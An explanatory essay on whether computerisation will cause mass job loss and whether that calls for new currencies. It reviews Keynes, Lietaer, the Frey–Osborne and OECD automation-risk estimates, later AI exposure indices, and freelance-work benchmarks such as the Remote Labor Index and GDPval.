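# Job loss from computerisation: the evidence, and whether it calls for new forms of value creation and money

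## The claim about jobs and the case for new money

Computerisation is the use of computer-controlled equipment, including software, robots and artificial intelligence (AI), to take over work tasks from people. How many jobs it will destroy has long been disputed. The current debate began in 2013, when two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk. Since then, many people have repeated that computers will take close to half of all jobs. Some writers argue that if paid jobs run short, society will need other ways of creating value and probably new currencies to reward people for it.

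Drawing a conclusion about money from a forecast about jobs requires several further assumptions, which are easier to see once a few terms are defined.

### Technological unemployment, tasks and exposure

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the term "technological unemployment" famous in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), where he called it a new disease that his readers would hear a great deal about. He meant unemployment that arises because machines save labour faster than people find new uses for it. By this definition, an invention that destroys jobs causes technological unemployment only if new work arrives too slowly to replace them.

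Keynes distinguished technological unemployment from the unemployment of a slump, as Skidelsky (2012) points out in *Labour's Paradise Lost*. In a slump, people lose their jobs because the economy has temporarily broken down, and Keynes's later *General Theory* gave governments tools against that. It is fairly clear how giving people more money could help when the problem is a lack of spending, but much less clear that it helps when employers no longer need the workers.

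Keynes thought technological unemployment was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", though writers often cite him as a prophet of mass joblessness. He predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He dreaded the leisure, because people trained to strive would not know what to do with it. He complained that the banking system was keeping interest rates too high, but he proposed no new kind of money. The fifteen-hour week has not come, and Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* describes his prediction as "far off the mark".

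Forecasts about computers also depend on whether they count tasks or jobs. A task is one activity, such as reading a scan. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person does, and a radiologist who reads scans also talks to patients, advises surgeons and trains juniors. Researchers use the word "exposure" for the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Exposure does not measure jobs lost. Suppose an office of ten people has an exposure of 40 percent, and software takes over all of those tasks and needs no supervision. If business stays the same, six people can now handle it. If lower prices bring in two-thirds more business, the office still needs all ten.

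*Computerisation threatens one-third of Finnish employment*, published by the Research Institute of the Finnish Economy in January 2014, rated a third of Finnish employment as highly susceptible to computerisation within a decade or two. That share is ten percentage points lower than in the United States, where the mix of occupations is different. The summary, but not the title, warns that mass unemployment need not follow, because the method leaves out changes in the tasks within an occupation and shifts between occupations.

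### What money does and what counts as value

Money serves as a unit of account for stating prices and debts, a means of payment, and a store of value that people can keep and spend later. A euro does all three, but a single instrument doesn't have to. For example, a babysitting circle can measure debts in hours and pay them with paper slips that expire at the end of the year, which makes the slips unsuitable for long-term saving.

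In business, "value creation" usually means producing something that customers will pay for. That definition leaves out plenty of useful work. A woman who looks after her elderly father at home does valuable work, but gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, does not include it. If she takes an office job and hires a carer, both jobs add to GDP. Maria Joutsenvirta, a researcher quoted in Aalto University's *Researchers are designing a digital local currency for Helsinki* (2018), says that households, local communities and volunteers working together create value that neither the monetary system nor GDP registers.

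A call for "new forms of value creation" can mean that people should invent new activities, or that somebody should start paying for work that people already do for free. Neither meaning depends on a collapse in employment. The Finnish public fund Sitra (2017) expects incomes to depend less and less on producing and consuming goods, and more on activities and interaction between people. It also notes that earlier waves of technology prompted wild predictions, and that more new jobs eventually appeared than old ones vanished.

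### Lietaer: jobless growth and complementary currencies

In *The Future of Money*, written around 2000, Bernard Lietaer tied unemployment in the information age directly to the design of money. He had been a senior official at Belgium's central bank, where he worked on the ECU, the forerunner of the euro, before becoming a currency trader. In the book he asks how billions more people will make a living when technology makes growth without jobs "a clear possibility". He had already set out much of the argument for the European Commission in *The social impact of electronic money* (1999).

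Lietaer's evidence for the job losses is rather thin. He repeats a forecast, which he credits to the International Metalworkers Federation, that within 30 years 2 percent of the world's labour force could produce all the goods anyone needs, and he asks what the other 98 percent will do. He doesn't show how the forecast was derived, and it covers only goods. Something like this has already happened in farming without leaving everyone else idle. By Lietaer's own figures, farming occupied over 80 percent of Americans in 1800 and 2.9 percent when he wrote. He also cites a statistic from the journalist William Greider that the world's 500 largest corporations had multiplied their sales about sevenfold in twenty years without adding staff. But Lietaer himself describes large firms handing work to outside suppliers and temporary agencies in those years, so their staff numbers could stay flat while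 employment grew elsewhere.

The American record also weakens Lietaer's case. Average US unemployment rose from 4.5 percent in the 1950s to 7.3 percent in the 1980s, which fits his argument, but it returned to its 1950s level in the 1990s, while computers were spreading everywhere. Lietaer replies that Americans were accepting worse jobs at lower pay. That may be a serious problem, but it is a problem of wages rather than technological unemployment.

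Lietaer makes a more interesting argument about why computers should differ from tractors. A farmer could become a coach builder, and a coach builder could learn to make cars, usually for more money. Lietaer sees no next job for an office worker once a computer handles the information. His argument rests on not being able to think of that job, and people who argued this way in the past were mostly wrong. The argument is stronger, though, if the technology might also be able to do the next job.

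Lietaer then rejects the usual remedies. Conservatives, he writes, deny that there is a lasting problem and wait for markets to solve it. His example from the left is the American writer Jeremy Rifkin, who wanted a shorter working week and a tax on the new technology to pay for vouchers for people working in non-profit organisations. Lietaer thinks no society can afford to support an ever-growing number of people on welfare, and that people lose their self-respect after years on it. He had a more specific reason for Europe, where governments that joined the euro would give up control of the money supply to a new central bank eager to prove its toughness, and would have to keep their deficits under 3 percent of GDP. Even so, the 1999 paper recommends continuing whatever conventional policies work, though the book is more dismissive of them.

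His own remedy starts from a distinction between a job, which people do mainly for the money, and work, which they do for its own sake. He argues that there is no shortage of work. Children and old people need care, houses need repair, and rivers need cleaning. People are willing to do all of it, but they lack someone with money to pay them. He therefore proposes that communities issue complementary currencies, which people use alongside national money within a place or network, or for a particular purpose. A competitive economy would continue in euros or dollars, and a cooperative local economy would grow beside it. He describes this as a tool for a transition of ten or twenty years, not a permanent solution.

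Lietaer diagnoses technological unemployment but proposes a remedy for a slump, and he does not resolve this tension. His main precedents are the local currencies that towns issued in the 1930s because the Depression had drained them of money, which in Keynes's terms was a slump. The remedy could still work, provided that much useful work remains that machines do not do and that only a lack of money holds back. But Lietaer also quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who compared the future of human labour with that of the horse after the tractor. If Leontief was right, such work would not last long. Lietaer's use of Keynes has a similar mismatch. He quotes the passage about dread and adds that "we are in this predicament now", although Keynes was worried about people with plenty and nothing to do, and Lietaer's unemployed have too little.

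### The Aalto group and Cohen: other reasons for new money

Later writers have called for new currencies without predicting job losses. In *Aalto Observatory for Digital Valuation Systems* (2018), Huttunen, Joutsenvirta and Nikander presented a research programme at Aalto University in Finland and called new thinking about value creation and money "one key to unlock a desirable change". Their concern about digitalisation is its effect on official statistics and taxation. When people rent out their own cars and flats through online platforms, the line between consumer and producer blurs, official figures miss part of the growth, and the tax base shrinks. The three also cite rising private debt, and they suspect that the way states and banks now create money itself produces inequality and repeated booms and busts.

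They proposed a set of experiments, some of which were meant to separate the three functions of money: trust between members would give the currency its value, a shared digital ledger would let it circulate, and an outside measure would serve as the unit of account. It was a position paper, and Huttunen and colleagues say that the evidence was still to come. The closest the group came to discussing unemployment was in the university's news item, where Joutsenvirta expressed the hope that local currencies could draw in unemployed young people and inactive pensioners, who were already at the edge of the labour market for whatever reason.

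Boyd Cohen (2017), in *The Rise of Alternative Currencies in Post-Capitalism*, opens with climate change and income inequality, which he says many people blame on market capitalism. He calls ordinary money "strong" because it rewards people who hoard it or lend it out for gain. He calls alternative currencies "weak" because people have little reason to accumulate them, and some penalise doing so. He argues that this discourages passive investment. Bitcoin, which he counts among the alternatives, doesn't fit this description well, because many buyers hold it hoping its price will rise.

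Cohen comes closer to the question of income in an article for the website Evonomics, adapted from his book *Post-Capitalist Entrepreneurship*. It discusses basic income, a regular cash payment to every person without a means test or a duty to work. The American author Andy Stern had proposed $1,000 a month for every adult. Cohen suggests that the national government might pay $600 of this and cities the other $400 in local currencies, to get around the objection that the state cannot afford the whole sum. He mentions job loss only once and gives no figure for it, saying that cities that make more of what they consume could offer alternatives to "disappearing employment opportunities in traditional industries".

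### The argument in five steps

Put together in its strongest form, the reasoning from computers to new money runs as follows.

1. Computers will take over a large share of present jobs.
2. New work will not replace them.
3. Wages will therefore stop giving most people an income.
4. Existing money, taxes and welfare cannot repair this.
5. New forms of value creation and new kinds of money can.

Lietaer accepts something close to all five steps, though for the third he often claims only that pay gets worse. The Aalto group and Cohen argue for new money without relying on the first three steps, so their proposals could be sound even if computers caused no net job loss. For the same reason, their arguments don't support a forecast about employment.

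Each step needs its own kind of evidence. For the first, researchers rate occupations and tasks, test AI systems on real paid work, and ask employers about their plans. The ratings measure exposure and the tests measure capability, but a job can score high on both without disappearing.

Economic theory, the history of earlier machines and recent employment data can all help answer whether new work appears. Theory can state the conditions under which automation reduces employment. The historical record is long and mostly reassuring, but earlier machines did a narrow range of things. Recent employment data cover machines that do a wider range, but only over a few years.

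The third step does not follow automatically from the second. Employment can hold up while pay falls, or fall for a minority while most people still live on wages. The relevant evidence for the third step is data on earnings, hours and the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital.

One workable tax or benefit would refute the claim that existing institutions cannot cope, so trials of cash payments and estimates of public revenue are both relevant. Lietaer's budget argument looks weakest on revenue. He assumes that welfare costs grow with automation, but if machines replace workers because they produce more cheaply, total output should grow too, and with it the amount a government could tax. Governments may still struggle to tax it, since the owners can move their capital abroad.

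The last step of the argument depends on what complementary currencies have done for their users, especially how much income they provided. Participation is a poor measure of that income. A scheme that gets neighbours to drive one another to the shops may be well worth having, but it would not replace a wage if no landlord accepted its currency for rent.

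## Estimates made by rating occupations and tasks

The argument starts from the claim that computers will take over a large share of present jobs. The numbers supporting this claim come mostly from ratings. Researchers judge whether a machine could do the work of an occupation, turn the judgement into a score, and count the people in jobs with high scores. For Germany, such estimates range from 12 to 59 percent of jobs. Both figures derive from the same 70 yes-or-no judgements, which Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers made for a 2013 paper.

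### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

Until then, economists had mostly expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down. Driving seemed safe from automation, and in 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane doubted that anybody could discover the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had several self-driving cars. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) concluded that computers were no longer limited to routine tasks. They argued that machines with enough data could learn almost any task, unless the task involved one of three unsolved engineering problems, which they called bottlenecks.

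- **Perception and manipulation.** A robot could find its way around a warehouse, especially once somebody had put bar-code stickers on the floor. An ordinary home was much harder, because it is cluttered and full of irregular objects. A robot that dropped something also had trouble noticing and putting it right.
- **Creative intelligence.** Programs could already turn out new drawings and new music. The difficulty was telling a program which of its novelties were any good, since people disagree about that and change their minds.
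- **Social intelligence.** This covers negotiation, persuasion and care. The chatbots of the time could not convince the judges of an annual contest that they were human, even in plain text.

Frey and Osborne put the idea into a small model of the economy, in which total output Q is

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

Here L_S is labour in tasks that machines can do, C is computer capital, L_NS is labour in tasks that a bottleneck protects, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula adds L_S and C, a unit of C can replace a unit of L_S. As computing gets cheaper, employers buy more of it, and workers move into the protected tasks. Nobody in this model becomes unemployed, although the paper became famous for its estimate of how many jobs computerisation puts at risk.

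The estimate uses O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks, skills and abilities of each occupation. Frey and Osborne matched it to the official employment statistics, which gave them 702 occupations with about 138 million jobs. With the machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt most confident about labelling and gave each a 1 or a 0. A 1 meant that the best existing equipment, given plenty of data, could do every task in the job.

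They also used nine O\*NET ratings for all 702 occupations to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others represent social intelligence. Most of the ratings measure how demanding the work is. On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges in crates at speed is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high.

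A statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier then linked the ratings to the labels. It fits a smooth function f, which takes the nine ratings of an occupation (together called x) and returns a single number. A standard formula converts that number into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

The probability is one half when f is 0, about 0.88 when f is 2, and about 0.12 when f is −2. Occupations with similar ratings get similar probabilities, so a job that resembles those labelled 1 gets a high probability. If a job resembles none of the labelled ones, its probability moves towards one half. Frey and Osborne also ran the classifier on the 70 labelled occupations so that it could correct labels that didn't fit the general pattern.

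To test the method, they trained it on a random half of the labelled occupations, predicted the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.894, compared with 0.827 for a simpler linear model. The score shows that the labels were consistent, not that they were correct. Nobody had a set of fully automated occupations to check them against, and both the labels and the list of bottlenecks drew on the same workshop in Oxford. If experts believe that machines cannot persuade people, they will give a 0 to jobs that rely on persuasion, and the classifier will then find that persuasion protects jobs.

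In the last step, Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 0.7 and low-risk if it was below 0.3. This put 47 percent of US employment at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. The high-risk group included cashiers, telemarketers, and most drivers, office clerks and factory workers. Most managers, teachers and health workers were at low risk. Paralegals were at high risk, but lawyers were not. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.38, and range from 0.003 to 0.99. With so wide a spread, most occupations are near one end of the range or the other, so a slightly different cut-off would probably have given a similar total.

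Frey and Osborne did not predict that 47 percent of jobs would disappear, and wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They gave the timescale only as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages and the price of machines, which determine whether automation is profitable, as well as laws and public resistance, which can delay it. They considered only jobs that existed in 2010, so the figure excludes any new kind of work. They also made no allowance for jobs that continue after losing some of their tasks.

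Still, the paper's wording partly explains the alarming interpretation. It describes its high-risk occupations as "jobs we expect could be automated relatively soon" and suggests treating the probability scale as a rough timeline, although a high probability that a machine could do a job doesn't show when a machine will do it.

### Why individual workers score lower

Other researchers soon applied the American scores to their own countries' mix of occupations, and arrived at one-third for Finland and 59 percent for Germany. This method assumes that bookkeepers in Germany do the same work as those in the United States, and that bookkeepers within each country all do the same work.

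Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, replaced that assumption with data from the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which workers in many countries describe their own tasks. Because the survey records only broad occupational groups, they gave each American in it several candidate Oxford scores. They then estimated how the scores vary with tasks, education, pay, firm size and other characteristics. They gave more weight to candidate scores close to the prediction and repeated the estimate until the weights settled.

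The resulting equation gives each worker a score. The score is lower for workers who cooperate with colleagues or influence other people, and higher for those who sell, exchange information or work with their hands. Only 9 percent of American workers scored 70 percent or more. The average share across 21 countries was also 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria.

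Bookkeeping clerks show where the difference comes from. Frey and Osborne put the occupation's probability of computerisation at 98 percent, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne rated at 92 percent, the share was 4 percent.

An invented example makes the arithmetic clearer. Suppose a town has 100 bookkeepers. Under the occupation rating they all score 0.98, so all 100 jobs count as at risk. Under a worker-level rating they might look like this:

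| Number of bookkeepers | What they mostly do | Score | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Enter invoices and payments | 0.85 | 20 |
| 50 | Enter invoices and talk to customers about late payments | 0.65 | 0 |
| 30 | Explain the accounts to managers and plan budgets | 0.35 | 0 |

The number of jobs at risk falls from 100 to 20, although the assumptions about what machines can do are the same. But if slightly better software raised every worker's score by 0.1, the count would rise from 20 to 70. The real worker-level scores also cluster towards the middle, so the 9 percent estimate is much more sensitive to the cut-off than the 47 percent estimate.

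Part of the drop is probably a statistical effect. The scores a regression predicts nearly always vary less than the scores it was fitted to, because the equation can't explain all the variation. Some jobs will therefore fall below 0.7 regardless of what the people in them do.

A more basic objection to judging jobs by their present tasks is that technology can remove the need for a task without performing it. Frey and Osborne raised this objection themselves ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, with the example of the lamplighters who once carried torches and ladders through American towns. Anyone who went through their tasks one by one would have called the job safe, because no machine could climb a lamppost. No such machine was ever built, but electric light made the climbing unnecessary, and before long a substation could switch on all the lamps at once. Similarly,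 the 50 bookkeepers in the middle row talk to customers because payments are late or don't match the invoices. A system that sorted out the payments might leave them with little reason to have those conversations.

The occupation rating probably counts too many jobs because it leaves out differences between people with the same job title. The worker-level rating may count too few because it doesn't allow for changes in how work is organised.

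The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published another worker-level estimate two years later. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, also started from the Oxford judgements and the PIAAC survey, but used finer occupational codes and kept closer to the bottlenecks that the Oxford experts had discussed. On average, 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries had an estimated automation risk above 70 percent. IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) puts that at over 66 million workers, with another 32 percent of jobs between 50 and 70 percent. With a 50 percent cut-off, the headline figure would have been 46 percent, close to the Oxford estimate that began the debate.

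The gap between 9 and 14 percent comes mainly from countries other than the United States, some of which Arntz and colleagues had not covered. Hyee notes in *Technological change and the labour market* that Nedelkoska and Quintini's figure for American jobs was 10 percent. For Slovakia, Arntz and colleagues' figures imply about 11 percent, while the OECD estimate is almost 35 percent. Norway is slightly above the United States in Arntz and colleagues' results but has the lowest share of all in the OECD's. It would be unwise to use either study to rank countries.

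### How the ratings fared by 2019

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compared the organisation's earlier estimates with what happened to employment in 21 countries between 2012, when most of the survey took place, and 2019. Employment grew by 12 percent in the average occupation. Countries with more jobs at risk did no worse than the others, even after the researchers allowed for differences in wealth, taxes and labour market rules. Part of the growth was a recovery from the financial crisis, but the countries the crisis had hit hardest were not the ones with the most jobs at risk.

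The ratings did better within countries. Employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and 18 percent in the safer half. The time workers stayed with one employer also fell somewhat more in risky occupations. The ratings therefore helped identify which occupations would grow slowly, though trade and rising education could explain part of the pattern.

They were much less informative about any particular occupation. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk of all 38 groups, with half of their jobs above the high-risk threshold, yet their numbers grew faster than those of every other group except information technology professionals. The steepest fall, 13.5 percent, was among clerical workers not classified elsewhere.

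Workers with little education looked more vulnerable than their employment figures suggest. In 2012, 74 percent of them were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 percent of highly educated workers. Their employment rate held up about as well as everyone else's, largely because their share of the working-age population fell by four percentage points over the period, roughly in step with the demand for their work.

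Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, tested Frey and Osborne's original Oxford scores against changes in US employment by occupation from 2013 to 2018. They traced several of the method's problems to the subjective decision to call an occupation fully automatable. In *Behind those headlines* (2019), an article for general readers, they described the predictions as "anything but accurate". Five years is a short test of a claim about the next decade or two, and Frey and Osborne had not forecast employment. But the criticism is fair when their figure is treated as an employment forecast, as many people were treating it.

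These checks cover a period before generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request. Hyee warns that evidence from those years is backward-looking, because few employers were using AI at the time. The checks are a good reason to distrust the old forecasts of mass job loss, but they can't show that newer systems will have equally mild effects.

### Ratings after generative AI

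By 2023 the original scores had a more obvious problem, because they had put journalists, software engineers, art directors, architects and scientists at low risk and language models could now write articles and code. A few pages before its results, the 2013 paper had even predicted that much of a software engineer's work might soon be computerisable. The classifier still ranked the occupation as safe because its only inputs were the nine ratings, on which creative work scores well.

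In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne accepted that machines had weakened two of the three bottlenecks. Their new rule of thumb for social tasks was that AI could take over whatever people do remotely, while meeting in person would keep its value. They thought AI would be good at recombining existing ideas but not at conceptual leaps, so it might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*. They still considered physical work in messy surroundings fairly safe from automation, partly because some mistakes there, such as a fatal traffic accident, can't be undone.

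They expected the jobs of telemarketers, forklift drivers and copy editors to disappear, but they did not expect widespread job loss. They compared the likely effect to Uber's effect on taxi drivers. Once satellite navigation made it unnecessary to know the streets, more people could drive a taxi, and the hourly earnings of existing drivers fell by about 10 percent in cities where Uber arrived. They thought average writers and designers would undercut better ones in the same way, lowering wages but leaving the number of jobs roughly unchanged.

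Other parts of the reappraisal are already out of date. Frey and Osborne suspected that language models were close to their upper limit because training data and money were running short. Models have improved enormously since. Frey and Osborne also thought it was a mistake to regard generative AI as an automation technology, since a person had to write each prompt and then choose and edit the result. AI agents now carry out long series of steps on their own. For example, an AI coding agent wrote and ran the scripts for some of the statistical checks in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a study of exposure.

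Newer ratings measure something different from the Oxford ratings. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, rated separate tasks instead of whole occupations. The title puns on "generative pre-trained transformers", the type of model behind ChatGPT, and "general-purpose technologies" such as electricity. A task counted as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Both human annotators and GPT-4 rated the tasks. By this measure, about 80 percent of US workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19 percent had jobs in which at least half were.

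These percentages measure something different from the 47 percent. Frey and Osborne gave an occupation a 1 only if equipment could do the entire job. Eloundou and colleagues also counted tasks that a person still does, but faster.

The changes in question and technology reversed the old ranking. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares several measures with wages. The Oxford scores have a correlation of −0.56 with pay, meaning that badly paid jobs looked most at risk, whereas the average of the measures has a correlation of +0.30. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) matches the Oxford scores to a recent index, occupation by occupation, and also reports a reversal. Food preparation assistants had the most jobs at risk in the OECD's 2018 ratings. In a later measure that Hyee describes, based on the abilities where AI has made most progress, they are among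 the least exposed, and managers and business professionals are among the most.

This makes it hard to treat successive estimates as growing evidence for one forecast. For example, someone who used the 2013 ranking as career advice might have left kitchen work to learn programming.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, is more cautious in its 2025 global index. The index combines the views of workers and experts with ratings by AI models to sort occupations by their level of exposure to generative AI. About one worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure, but only 3.3 percent of world employment is in the highest category. The ILO expects most of these jobs to change rather than disappear.

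By 2026 language models were doing much of the rating. For the index in *The atomic structure of work*, four models rate how well machines could perform each detailed work activity in O\*NET. A separate score, from 1 to 5, measures the risk to a business of handing the activity to a machine, and a high score rules out automation however capable the machine is. This accounts for one of the practical obstacles that the Oxford estimate left out. The researchers calibrated the scores against 31 human experts, though only on a sample of 100 activities. *Who Counts as Exposed?* also uses language models to measure exposure, and its index is open for other researchers to re-estimate.

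The US group TechEquity objects to this method. Its *AI & Jobs* reviews 28 widely cited studies. Thirteen found that AI was causing or would cause substantial job losses, thirteen found the outcome unclear, and two predicted that new jobs would make up for any losses. More than half of the first group used an AI model to decide what AI could do. TechEquity also complains that the ratings treat a job as a list of separate tasks and assume that employers will replace a worker whenever a machine can do the work. The complaint about separate tasks is sound and resembles Frey and Osborne's point about lamplighters. The complaint about employers applies better to the headlines than to the original studies, since Frey and Osborne explicitly declined to make that assumption.

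A more direct approach is to look at what people already use AI for. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic began publishing an economic index based on millions of conversations with its model Claude, matching the conversations to tasks in O\*NET. In the first edition, about 36 percent of occupations showed Claude being used for at least a quarter of their tasks. In slightly more than half of the conversations, people worked with the model rather than handing the task over.

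Usage data avoid guesswork about what a machine might be able to do, but they cover only one company's customers, who may not resemble other workers. Users' jobs can also be unclear, since a conversation about a contract could come from a lawyer, a student or someone in a dispute with a landlord. The data don't show whether the answer was any good or whether an employer then needed fewer people. TechEquity adds that Anthropic's own model sorts the conversations, and argues that researchers also need data from workers and from the firms that adopt AI.

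Economists now use scores based on ratings and scores based on usage to look for effects of AI in employment records. If unemployment rises in an occupation with a high score, that is not proof that AI caused it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the risk of unemployment in the most exposed US occupations was already rising before ChatGPT came out.

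## Tests of AI on paid work, and what employers and forecasters expect

Exposure ratings depend on people's opinions of what a machine could do. Since 2025, researchers have been checking such opinions by giving AI systems work that people are paid to do and comparing the results with a professional's. AI systems are improving very quickly at self-contained projects, but whether forecasts of mass unemployment come true also depends on how employers and customers respond.

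### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, or at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. They bought samples of past work from 358 experienced freelancers recruited through the online marketplace Upwork, and added some projects from elsewhere. Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the work, and what the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few long projects raised the averages to 29 hours and $633.

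An agent receives the brief and the files, and then works without further help. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's, imagine themselves as a reasonable client, and choose one of three grades:

1. The client would not accept the agent's work.
2. The client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's work does.
3. The client would accept it, and it is better than the professional's work.

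The majority decides each project's grade. The automation rate is the percentage of projects graded 2 or 3, so an agent gets no credit for nearly finishing one.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' work, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupt files in 18 percent. Some videos ran eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

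The scores then rose fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Anthropic announced that model's successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) cites Anthropic's results of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

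| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Part of the increase came from giving the agents more resources. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that agents in the first round had an hour per project and little suitable software. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives their spending limit as $30 per project. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit rose to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which cost more to run.

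Better test conditions probably don't explain most of the rise in scores. Claude Opus 4.5 had much more time and software than the first agents but still scored under 4 percent. In the July round, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with similar tools, although Fable 5 had a larger budget.

The automation rate also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $10,000 design project. The projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2 percent, about half its automation rate. To estimate what clients could save, Mazeika and colleagues use a second measure:

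saving = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable cost of each project) / (sum of the human prices)

When an agent fails, the cheapest acceptable cost is the human price, so that project contributes no saving. The formula leaves out what the client spent on the failed attempt. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 limit on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 in attempts at a success rate of 15.8 percent, which is more than the average human price, and about $360 at 41.3 percent. Most attempts cost less than the limit, so the price of running the agents is unlikely to protect freelancers for long.

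Someone also has to check the work. When GPT-5.5 was asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom, it delivered an attractive image from an image generator, but the 3D model the image was supposed to show was malformed. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older AI models. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent.

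The human verdicts also have weaknesses. In the first round, evaluations took 11 minutes on average, which is short for work that took a professional several days. The evaluators agreed 94 percent of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to drop as the agents' work became more complex.

The index's makers have a stake in its results. The Center for AI Safety warns about the dangers of AI, and Scale AI and Anthropic sell to customers who want capable systems. But the index's very low scores in 2025 did not particularly suit any of them.

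### What a completed project leaves out

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so a score of 41.3 percent does not mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of jobs, and Hinchcliffe gives the same warning. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take months to judge. They also needed projects that evaluators could inspect on a screen, so the index includes a lot of design, animation and audio but no back-end programming.

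The exclusions matter because every brief in the index is complete, whereas much of an ordinary design job is finding out what the client wants, often by showing a first version and hearing what is wrong with it. An employee also has to know which of the company's files are out of date and who must approve a decision. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that if AI systems score highly, professionals will spend less time on execution and more on planning, delegating and checking. They compare this to the effect of coding agents on programming.

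That reasoning is more reassuring for employees than for freelancers. An illustrator who sells finished pictures loses a sale each time a client gets an acceptable picture from an AI agent, even if no agent could run the illustrator's business. For people who sell separate projects, the index comes much closer to measuring work at risk.

It does not measure how clients respond. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Some freelancers are clearly gaining from AI, but the larger budgets don't show whether freelancers as a whole earn more. Both companies also benefit if people believe that AI brings new work.

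The length of a project is a poor guide to whether an AI agent can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

### GDPval and Epoch's own work

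OpenAI's test GDPval gave a very different picture of AI at about the same time. OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or compiling a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a human's and choose the better or call a tie.

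By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, the experts preferred the work of GPT-5.2 Pro in 60 percent of comparisons and judged another 14 percent to be ties. In the same month, the top score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 percent. GDPval tasks mostly require text and office documents, which language models handle well, whereas the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index often require images, sound or 3D models. The GDPval tasks are also invented, and they either include all the necessary information or can be solved with a web search. About 5 percent of them became easier with time, because they require an analysis of a period that has since passed.

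Both tests were sound enough, but neither sample of tasks represents all paid work on a computer. In February 2026, a person who read only the GDPval result might have concluded that AI could already do most office work, while someone who read only the other test's result might have thought it could do almost none.

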